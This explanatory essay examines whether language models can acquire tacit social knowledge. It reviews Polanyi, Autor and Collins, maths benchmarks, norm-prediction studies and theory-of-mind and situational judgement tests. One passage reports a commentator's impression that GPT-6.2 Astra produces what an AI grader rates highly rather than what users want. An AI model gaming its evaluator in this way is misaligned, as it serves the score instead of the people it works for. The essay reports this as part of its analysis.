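# Tacit social knowledge and judgement tasks as limits of current AI

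## What is tacit social knowledge, and which tasks depend on it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state as rules. For example, a fiction editor may read a chapter of a manuscript and know that it drags. If the author asks why, she may say that the quarrel comes too late and that the reader has already guessed the secret. The author can fix both problems and the chapter may still drag. The editor was right about the chapter, but she was guessing at the reasons for her judgement. No short rule, such as "start every scene late", would hold across the novels she admires. She relies on tacit social knowledge, which is tacit knowledge of how people feel, judge, respond and deal with one another. In her case, it is knowledge of how long strangers will keep reading when they learn nothing new.

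Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, and they now write fluent prose and prove new theorems. People who study these models disagree about whether they can also do work like the editor's, such as writing a novel that people want to read, guessing what an audience will like, or running an organisation. Some think such work marks a limit of current AI, while others think the models have had the wrong training for it, or too little.

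### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that a thorough course in the theory of the motorcar does not teach someone to drive. The economist Autor (2014) used Polanyi's remark in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* to explain which jobs computers had taken over and which they had not. A conventional program is a list of instructions, so a programmer has to understand every step of a task before a computer can carry it out. If people do a task well without knowing the steps, the programmer can't write the instructions. Autor named this constraint Polanyi's paradox. His examples range from breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph.

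Autor and two colleagues had earlier sorted work by how far it follows rules. Routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, follow an exhaustive set of rules. Abstract tasks require intuition, creativity and persuasion, and are done mostly by professionals and managers. Manual tasks, such as cleaning or home care, require adapting to a place and the people in it. If computers replace only routine tasks, employment should shrink in the middle of the pay scale, where clerks and machine operators work, and grow at both ends. Employment in the United States roughly followed this pattern. Sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Autor also lists trade, offshoring and the decline of unions as causes. He found that growth at the top of the pay scale slowed after 2000, which the paradox does not explain.

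He also described a way round the paradox. Nobody can list the features that make something a chair, since some chairs have no back and others no legs, yet a child recognises one at once. A machine-learning program instead infers statistically, from a large collection of labelled pictures, which features go with the label "chair". In 2014 Autor found the results inconsistent and computer scientists divided. Some expected that more data and computing power would bring the method to human level or past it; others suspected that it would only ever be right on average and would miss the exceptions that matter most. He also noted that programmers cannot get such a program to explain its decisions, which puts it in roughly the editor's position. The old argument that nobody can automate what nobody can state therefore no longer holds in general, but the method still needs examples, with some sign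 of which ones are good.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Whether suitable examples exist depends partly on why the knowledge went unstated. The sociologist Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three reasons. He came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He compared their learning to learning a language rather than gathering separate pieces of information.

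Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't, either because someone is keeping a secret or because an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a longtime employee of a publishing house might never think to mention that one big buyer hates prologues, but would say so if asked. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. The usual example, given in Chicago Reference's description of Collins's book on the subject, is balancing on a bicycle. Riders cannot say how they do it, though Collins thinks science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge is the hard case. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of the same book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and regards individuals as parasites on it.

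Baking shows the difference. In the 1980s engineers at Matsushita, now Panasonic, struggled to make a home bread machine that kneaded properly. One member of the team apprenticed herself to a hotel baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of trials, the team had a prototype that did the same. Collins, who analyses a master baker's work in his book, accepts that machines can take over much of it. But he thinks they cannot take over the judgement of how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. The people who eat the bread set that standard, so studying the baker's movements more closely would not reveal it.

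Tacit social knowledge is mostly collective. What counts as slow, funny, insulting or stale depends on a group of people and changes as they change. Much of this knowledge is also relational, especially in organisations, where nobody has written down who really decides or which customer pays late. The somatic part is small for a novelist and larger for a shopkeeper who deals with customers face to face. Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person using them, so a beginner's failure does not reveal which one is missing. The same should be true of a machine's failure, which makes it harder to choose a remedy, because each kind calls for a different one. Someone can supply missing relational knowledge just by stating it. Collins sees no way of making collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", although he allows that some genius may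 yet find one. He does not credit machines with any knowledge, because they do not share human social life.

### Judgement tasks and checkable tasks

Some tasks that draw on tacit knowledge are much harder to learn than others. The hard ones, called judgement tasks here, have four features: nobody can state a procedure that reliably gives a good result, nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good by inspecting it, feedback comes late (often long after the work ends), and success depends on how other people react. The opposite is a checkable task, whose answer a person or a program can verify quickly and mechanically.

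| Task | Stated procedure? | Quick check? | When feedback comes | Depends on people's reactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a popular novel | No | No | After months or years | Yes |
| Predicting what an audience will like | No | Only for works already released | After hours or years | Yes |
| Running an organisation | For parts of it | For parts of it | After days or years | Yes |
| Choosing a headline | No | No | Within hours | Yes |
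| Proving a theorem | Rarely | Yes, in a formal language | Within minutes | No |
| Writing a program that passes given tests | Partly | Yes | Within minutes | No |

Writing a novel fits the definition best. Manuals on plot exist, but many people who follow them write books that readers don't finish. Getting one reader's opinion of a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours, at 250 words a minute. Sales figures may come a year or more later, and they also reflect the cover, the price and the luck of an early review.

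Predicting taste is an unusual case because guesses can be checked quickly only when the outcome is already known. A researcher can use box-office figures to score thousands of guesses about last year's films in seconds, provided that the forecaster or model has not already seen the figures. A forecast for a film that opens next spring cannot be checked until the film is released, and by then tastes may differ from last year's.

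An organisation's tasks vary in how fully they can be written down as procedures and in how clear their feedback is. Payroll is one of Autor's examples of work with a complete procedure, and the bank balance provides a number every day. It may take years to learn whether promoting one manager over another was wise, and in that time changes in prices, rivals and many other decisions will also have affected the results. The delay is a smaller problem than attribution, because nobody can tell which decision produced the results.

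Finding a proof rarely has a stated procedure either, so the missing procedure can't be all that makes these tasks difficult. Mathematicians choose an approach by a feel for the problem that they can hardly write down any better than the editor can write down hers. Unlike the editor's work, though, a finished proof can be checked mechanically once a mathematician puts it into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step. A learner with a reliable check can try thousands of hunches and keep those that work, without anyone stating the rule behind them.

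Feedback that depends on people is not always slow. A news site can show two versions of a headline to random halves of its visitors in the morning and count the clicks by lunchtime. No one can state the rule for a good headline, and its success depends entirely on human reactions, but the site can run such a test every day. Search engines work in a similar way. Autor gives the example of people who type "degrees bacon". If most of them click on links about the actor Kevin Bacon and not on cooking temperatures, the engine moves the actor's links up. Clicks record what people did (revealed behaviour), which can differ from what they say they like (stated preference). A reader may click on a headline and feel cheated by the article. A novelist could test the first page this way, but would struggle to test the ninth chapter, because its effect depends on the eight before it.

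Programming includes both checkable tasks and judgement tasks. Tests can check whether a program does what someone thought to write down, but making a program that people enjoy using also takes judgement.

### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. A training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Anything the model learns about people at this stage is a by-product of learning to predict what someone wrote next.

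Prompting means giving a model instructions, and perhaps a few examples, without changing its weights. A better prompt sometimes brings out an ability that a plain request did not. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can already do.

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as the collected novels of a few dozen writers.

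In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and the training program makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Software can score a computer program by running tests on it. To score a short story, developers can use a reward model, which has learned to predict human approval, or an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output. Both are substitutes for human readers and may score a story differently than readers would.

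A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare models.

When a model's novel sells poorly, there are several possible explanations, and we can't tell from the sales figure alone which is right. Pretraining may not have supplied the necessary knowledge. The model may have the knowledge but not show it when prompted in the ordinary way, in which case better elicitation would help. Reinforcement learning may have had too little feedback, because the model must write a whole book to get one useful score (the task has a long effective horizon). Or the book may have failed for reasons nobody could have predicted, and an excellent human novelist would have done no better.

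### Why attention has moved away from mathematics

Five years ago, OpenAI researchers gave a model basic maths problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent. The model scored 55 per cent, which delighted the researchers, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level maths problems. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last problem in the tier and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated, meaning it has little left to measure.

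Scores rose steeply. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, set a record of 38 per cent on an older version of the problem set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in that version, but there is no sign that this access inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score. The model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those Epoch had held back.

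Mint attributes the speed partly to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes more easily than in "messier domains". That fits the account of reinforcement learning above, and events in October 2026 show how far such checking can extend. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, with an average of three hours' computing for each solution found. Three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs, had to be withdrawn. An expert still has to read a proof written in ordinary prose, so even mathematics is quick to check only when the proof is formal. Software can reject a failed formal proof with almost no effort, whereas one reader would need about fourteen working years to sift 4,000 novels at seven hours each.

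A problem can be hard even when its answer can be checked. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and used the proof assistant Lean to check the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. Bloom had chosen the 68 from 652 candidates partly for their mathematical interest, a choice that no proof assistant could have checked. Some checkable work is therefore still out of reach at that price, so a low score on a judgement task does not by itself show that a lack of tacit knowledge is the cause.

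Complaints about the newest models nonetheless tend not to be about their mathematics. In late November 2026, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also seemed to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user had in mind. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of the point at the launch, writing that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

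## Can this knowledge be learned from text?

The simplest argument that this knowledge can't be learned from text is that people never write down some of what they know about one another, and a language model learns only from what people have written. If both premises are true, the model lacks that unwritten knowledge, and a larger model trained on the same text would lack it too.

The argument that models can't learn this knowledge from text has two premises, that some social knowledge is not written down and that a model can learn only what is written down. "Written down" can mean stated as a rule or present only as traces in text. If it means stated as a rule, the first premise is true, since no editor has written out how long strangers will keep reading. But the second is false, because a model also learns from sentences that state no rule. For example, a novel shows what people do after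 an insult, and its reviews show whether readers believed it. If traces also count as "written down", the second premise is roughly right, but the first is true only if some social knowledge leaves no usable trace in text. Collins has made the best case that some of it leaves none.

### The argument from socialisation

*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that people acquire knowledge by becoming members of groups. In the family, a child learns to speak and picks up basic moral ideas, such as the difference between truth and lies. School adds written language, and a university or an apprenticeship adds the language and skills of a trade. A language model starts partway through the school stage and learns everything from the internet. It misses the years in which a few trusted people describe the world in the same way every day. Collins thinks this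 narrowness makes early learning possible. A child whose parents gave the same toy a new name each morning would never learn to name anything. The internet, by contrast, offers every opinion at once, and fringe opinions often have the most active promoters.

Collins argues that consciousness alone would not give a model a stable picture of the world. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family. This child would not form one either, despite being conscious.

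His best evidence comes from adult scientists. He once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor, which claimed that the standard detector design could not work. They recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. Collins and Thorne (2026) list the reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, something about the style was off, the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and attacks on relativity were no longer of interest. These reasons are hard to turn into rules. Software could count self-citations, but nobody knows where to set the limit, and Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper might fail the test. The physicists had learned what to ignore largely by talking to one another in a small, closed field, and a model that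 can read their journals still has no access to those conversations.

Collins and Thorne allow that a model might happen to reach similar verdicts, because fringe work carries little weight in the written record. They object that a model relying on the same statistics would reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists briefly consider even a wild idea if it comes from someone they respect. That is a fair objection to counting citations. But Collins and Thorne don't report showing the fringe paper to a model, so it is a guess that a model would judge it less well than the physicists did.

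Much unwritten knowledge also eventually gets written down. The laser that Collins studied in the 1970s worked only if the wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode was short. Scientists who built it from a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, as anyone would, and their lasers failed. Those who learned from a group with a working laser copied its odd practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, and they could succeed without knowing why. People later explained the difference in terms of inductance, and then anyone could read about it. Collins and Thorne think knowledge generally moves from talk to text in this way, while new unwritten knowledge keeps arriving. If so, a model lags behind the people it learns from by however long they take to write things down. That lag could matter a great deal for judging which kind of thriller readers have just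 grown tired of, though it hardly matters for knowing how to behave at a funeral.

Collins concedes that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, can learn rules that no human has stated for them. He also holds that "language contains practice", meaning that someone immersed in a group's talk can pass for a member without doing the group's work. He has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, in tests where a judge questions a real member and an impostor. If talk is enough, a machine doesn't need a body, and the remaining question is whether writing can stand in for talk. Collins thinks future machines could understand speech and recognise objects well enough to be brought up in something like a family. He and Thorne expect models to start learning from speech soon, though they consider this dangerous, because a model would have none of the limits that expert groups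 place on whom they listen to. The strongest version of the argument is therefore about how developers train models now, and it leaves open what a machine could learn from other sources.

### Thirteen kinds of failure

Collins, Thorne and two colleagues have since sorted the failures of language models into 13 kinds, all of which they trace to where the models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, which means checking one's own grounds before claiming to know something. Four concern how models deal with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Met's announcement of the work, *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), gives examples. One is a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis, whereas schoolchildren learn when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they are unsure. Another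 is that whoever trains or adjusts a model can slant its answers for political or commercial ends.

The classification is useful as a checklist, but it can't show that the failures have a common cause. A model might answer every question because its training rewarded answers more than admissions of ignorance. That would be a fault in the feedback, and more knowledge of human society might not fix it.

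Two failures that Collins and Thorne describe in their paper on scientific discourse raise the same doubt. The first involves a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the standard problem, one of three boxes hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the third. Switching wins the car two times in three. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version in which the players had survived an apocalypse, and all 20 advised switching. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne excluded two of them for giving no explanation and two for disputing the standard solution. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

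The second comes from the writer Nikhil Anand, who altered Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a radioactive trigger may or may not kill a cat in a box. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when put in the box and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, because so much text discusses the original puzzle that the model misses the change.

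Neither case shows that the models lacked the knowledge. The facts that goats give milk and that dead cats don't come back to life appear in plenty of books. One of the 20 models mentioned the limited resources of a post-apocalyptic world before it recommended switching. It seems more likely that the models had the relevant facts but answered the familiar puzzle instead. Collins and Thorne could have checked by asking each model what a survivor would want, but they don't report doing so.

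They also argue that models appear to get cleverer mainly because later models learn from online discussion of the puzzles, or because developers correct the answers by hand. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still advised switching when the boxes had glass doors, but about a year later it got this right. Collins then invented a version with solid doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how. The result is difficult to explain on their account, since presumably nobody had discussed that version before.

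### Learning norms from examples

A program can learn to recognise chairs without anyone defining a chair, and a model might learn manners from text in the same way. Everyday norms are a good test, because hardly anyone writes down how acceptable it is to whistle in a lift. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting or reading, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. In a January 2023 survey, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

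In May 2025 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the human averages. The researchers then measured how far, on average, the model's estimates and each person's ratings fell from the group's average. The model's estimates were closer than the ratings of any of the 555 people. Because people could give only whole numbers while the model could use decimals, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which were still closer than the ratings of 553 people. In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models.

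| Model | Average error (points on the 0–9 scale) | People outperformed | People outperformed, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 tracked the differences between scenarios slightly better than GPT-4.5, accounting for 91 per cent of the variation, but its numbers were further from the human averages. Claude Sonnet 4 often repeated a few values, such as 4.25 and 6.75. Some of the error therefore probably comes from how a model turns a judgement into a number.

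The comparison favours the models, though, because they had to estimate an average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half the raters gave kissing at the cinema a 2 and the other half a 7. The average would be 4.5, and everyone would be 2.5 points off, including people who knew exactly how opinion was divided. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, not just stating a preference.

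A follow-up preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removes most of this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate too. Six models still clearly beat the average person, which is a weaker result than beating all 555 but a fairer comparison. Many people gave extreme, right-or-wrong estimates even when asked about an average.

These results are strong evidence against the simple argument. The models did not need the norms stated as rules or first-hand experience, such as riding a bus. The survey extends a design that two psychologists published in 1974, so the training text may have included discussions of the older ratings, which could have helped the models. But that would not explain why they did so well across hundreds of combinations of behaviour and place, unless the older study covered most of them.

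### Where the models go wrong together

When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. A correlation of 0 would mean no such tendency, and 1 would mean a perfect match. Some overlap is bound to appear because every model is compared with the same human average, which is slightly off because it is based on a few dozen raters. But the average is typically off by about 0.3 of a point, too little to explain most of the overlap.

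All four models rated mumbling at the cinema two to three points worse than Americans did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the word has negative connotations, although mumbling is the politest way to speak during a film. All four were too lenient about kissing there, perhaps because novels and films often show couples kissing in cinemas but rarely mention the people sitting behind them. If so, text does record the behaviour, but selectively and in a flattering light. Three of the four rated reading in church too low, with GPT-4.5 giving it 2.73 against a human average of 6.43. The researchers think the human raters had hymns and scripture in mind, which the models did not take into account. They call these explanations speculative. At least one of the largest errors was unique to GPT-4.5, which rated waving to a friend in one's own room nearly five points too low, while the other three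 models were within about a point.

In the follow-up preprint, averaging the estimates of several models gave little improvement because the models shared the same errors. A publisher that consulted five models about a manuscript might therefore mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The survey was also entirely American. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 norms and found that the norms differed between societies. Models capture those differences less well, as *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a similar pattern for moral values, with models overestimating the moral concerns of Western countries and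 underestimating those of others. One would roughly expect this if models learn from traces and some societies leave far more of them in the training text. But the 2026 study of norms also raises the possibility that questions in English fail to bring out what a model has learned from other languages. It notes earlier evidence, however, that asking in the local language doesn't necessarily help.

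### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Strimling and colleagues asked the models only for numbers, and predicting an average is different from dealing with a person. An average of 4.57 for kissing at the cinema does not show whether a particular date would welcome it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that someone who recognises a norm must also anticipate who will enforce it and how, whether by public shaming or by prison. For example, a manager who knows that a pay cut is unfair still has to guess who will resign over it.

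Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, discusses a study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. This extends prediction from manners to how people respond when a researcher tries to change their minds. He warns against treating such predictions as understanding.

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, goes furthest. He grants that chatbots have knowledge, since they so often answer correctly, but argues that they don't base their behaviour in conversation on it. He also argues that more data and more training of the same kind won't fix this, because the fault lies in the core training technique. His argument is philosophical, but part of it can be tested. A researcher could ask a model to rate remarks for tactlessness and then see whether it makes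 the same remarks in conversation. If it avoids the ones it rated as tactless, and its behaviour changes when its ratings change, the disconnect is not complete. In fiction, an example of the disconnect would be a model that can tell when someone else's chapter drags but doesn't avoid the same problem in its own.

### Four explanations of a poor result

Suppose a model does badly at predicting which of two opening chapters more readers will finish. The same four explanations apply as for a novel that sells poorly, and each implies different results from further tests.

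| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Better prompts and a few examples don't help, but new material about these readers does | The model succeeds once someone rewords the question |
| The model has the knowledge but doesn't show it | A new prompt or a little fine-tuning helps at once, even with genres outside the examples | Only a large amount of new material helps |
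| The model gets too little feedback to learn the task | Its score climbs as it makes more attempts and learns the result of each | Its score stays flat after thousands of such attempts |
| Nobody can predict the outcome | Experienced editors do no better, and new groups of readers reverse the result | Some forecasters beat chance year after year |

It makes sense to test for unpredictability first. If two random groups of readers disagree about the chapters as often as the model disagrees with either group, there may be little left for a better model to get right.

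Rewording the question is the easiest way to test the remaining cases. A researcher could, for example, ask the models about reading a hymn book in church. If their estimates rose to match the human average, the models had already learned the norm, and the error came from the wording of the original question. A failure would show much less, because a better prompt might still work. Fine-tuning is a stronger test, and researchers have tried it on short fiction and on predictions of audience taste. A few dozen examples can't teach a model much about genres they don't include, so improvement on those genres suggests that the knowledge was already present. If the model improves only on chapters much like the examples, it may just have learned something new from them.

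Missing knowledge and scarce feedback are the hardest to separate, because each result also gives the model information about readers. To separate them, researchers could give transcripts of readers discussing other books to one copy of the model, and thousands of chapter pairs with the winner marked to another. If the transcripts alone close the gap, the model lacked information that people could have told it. If only the marked pairs help, it needed practice, as the editor probably did. The physicists' case calls for the first kind of test, using recordings of their conversations, if they agree to be recorded.

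## How well do models do on tests of social understanding?

Estimating how Americans rate a behaviour, such as whistling in a lift, is easier than dealing with someone who is doing it. Psychologists have devised many harder tests of how well someone understands other people, and AI researchers have given many of them to language models, along with new ones of their own. The tests range from simple ones, with a few sentences and a question that has one right answer, to lifelike ones, in which the model has to change a stranger's mind in conversation. Models now beat the average person on several of these tests, but a high score can have causes other than social understanding. The questions may have been in the model's training text, their wording may hint at the answer, or the answer key may only record what most people think.

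### False beliefs

The best-known test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, is a story that the psychologists Wimmer and Perner told children in the early 1980s. Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Wimmer and Perner asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home.

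Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he did not see his mother move the chocolate to the green one. To answer correctly, a child has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where Maxi last saw it. A child who tracks only the chocolate says "green". None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds.

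A language model could answer correctly without considering what Maxi believes, because psychologists have written about the story and its variants for decades and the model may have learned the answer from those texts. It could also have learned to always name the old location. A version in which Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches would test for this. His belief is then true, so he will look in the green cupboard, and a model that always names the old location will get it wrong.

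Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran this check on 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 12 stories in 16 versions each. They also searched the published training data of one model family, OLMo, and confirmed that it did not contain the stories. They varied what the character saw and the wording of the last sentence, which the model had to complete. For Maxi, that sentence would be either "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the…" or "Maxi goes to get the chocolate from the…". They counted the location to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer.

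Both sentences call for the same answer, so the choice between them should make no difference. In fact it made a large one. The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion weights, had these scores at the end of pretraining, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| What the character saw | Correct with "thinks" | Correct with "goes" |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the move (false belief) | 98% | 83% |
| Watched the move (true belief) | 35% | 75% |

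Adults get 83 per cent of the false-belief questions right. This model does better when those questions use the word "thinks", so a researcher who tested nothing else would conclude that it had overtaken people. But it does worse than chance when the character has seen everything that happened.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the problem to how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who writes "Alex thinks the shop is open" usually doubts that it is open or knows that it is closed, and would otherwise write "knows". The models seem to have learned that "thinks" signals a false belief. To test this, the researchers measured how the internal activity of a smaller OLMo model differed between the "thinks" and "goes" wordings, then added that difference while the model read the "goes" versions. The model did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, as they had expected.

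The models had learned a real pattern in how people talk, and it affected their answers more than the events of the story did. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of wording somewhat, while training them to reason increased it. The largest commercial models were not among the 17 tested. Their answers may vary less with wording, but a good score on one wording would not show that.

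Wording also matters when a person states a belief outright. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions based on 1,000 short statements, half true and half false. In one kind of question, a user says he believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true, but GPT-4o answered that it could not be determined. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed 92.1 per cent of users' true beliefs but only 54.4 per cent of their false ones. The score for false beliefs rose to 80.7 per cent when the questions attributed them to a named person, such as James or Mary, instead of the user.

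A model with no idea of what a belief is would have failed with James too. More likely, the models checked whether the claim was true when the user had asked about something else. A manager with that habit would do badly, because she has to notice that an employee believes he is about to lose his job before she can tell him that he isn't. All fifteen models are now old, and their scores are out of date. A 2026 follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, indicates that phrasing still matters. It varies the verb in 18 ways and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking.

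### Choosing the best reply

Models from 2023 and 2024 already did well on other written tests, which ask what someone feels or what one should do about it. GPT-4 matched or beat 1,907 people on irony, hints, false beliefs and strange stories, and fell short only on faux pas, according to the review of earlier work in *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81 per cent on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56 per cent for people. The human average comes from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the people and the models were not tested side by side.

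Employers have long used situational judgement tests, which describe an awkward moment at work and offer several possible responses. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots one such test, with 12 situations and four options each. The test-taker picks the best and the worst option, gaining a point for each correct pick and losing one for naming the worst option as best or the best as worst, so scores run from −24 to 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten runs. Microsoft Copilot (17.5) and you.com's assistant (16.8) also beat the 276 human test-takers, who averaged 14.2, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as the humans. The humans were applicants for pilot training, who do better than most people on such tests.

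The chatbots could not have looked up the answers, because the key was unpublished. It was based on 109 experts' ratings of how effective each option was, so a "correct" answer is one that matches their average opinion. Models are good at estimating average opinion about everyday norms, which gives them an advantage on a test of this kind. The experts were Western, and Mittelstädt said in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) that the answers might fit other cultures less well.

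In one of the 12 situations, all five chatbots missed the best option in all ten runs, although 59 per cent of the applicants found it. Models also shared errors on the norms.

Psychologists trust situational judgement tests because people who score well on them tend to cooperate better and do better at their jobs. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether this holds for chatbots. A person who can pick the tactful reply from a list has usually learned to do so by dealing with people, and so can often produce one, but a model may have learned this from written advice.

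A newer test of this type, NICE (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has 137 items set in Chinese contexts and covers 11 areas of social skill. Each item gives three responses to a situation, and the model must rank them from best to worst. An answer counts only if the whole order is correct, so guessing would succeed one time in six. The researchers tested five models from 2026 and 14 Chinese adults.

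| | All 137 items | 12 items on communication |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 72.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| People (average of 14) | 70.4% | 51.8% |

The models' lead comes mostly from items on social responsibility, staying in character and using emotions. Communication is the only area in which people clearly did better, and the two best models overall did worst in it. Qi and colleagues treat this as a consistent weakness, though the gap between the average model and the average person is small in absolute terms, at about one item in twelve.

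One item concerns how to behave at a first meeting, and one of the options is to bow at 180 degrees, which would mean folding the body in half. Ten of the 14 people ranked this last. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5's explanation was that the bow expressed politeness. Text nearly always describes bowing as polite. As with mumbling at the cinema, the models appear to have relied on the word's usual associations rather than the situation described.

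### Watching people

Models have less to work out in written tests because whoever wrote the description has already picked out what matters. In 2025, Garcia and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested more than 350 models using three-second videos. People rated the videos on features such as whether the people in them were interacting, and the researchers tried to predict these ratings from each model's internal activity. Image models did poorly on actions and social interactions. Language models given only a one-sentence caption written by a human viewer did better than models given the pictures.

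This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in seeing the scene, since models could do more with it once a person had put it into words. The way the models process video may be part of the reason. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), which uses the same 351 vision models, image models process seven still frames from a clip separately, and the researchers average the results. That average cannot show who turned to whom first. Many of the 351 were also older systems for labelling pictures, so these results are weak evidence about a chatbot of late 2026 that accepts video.

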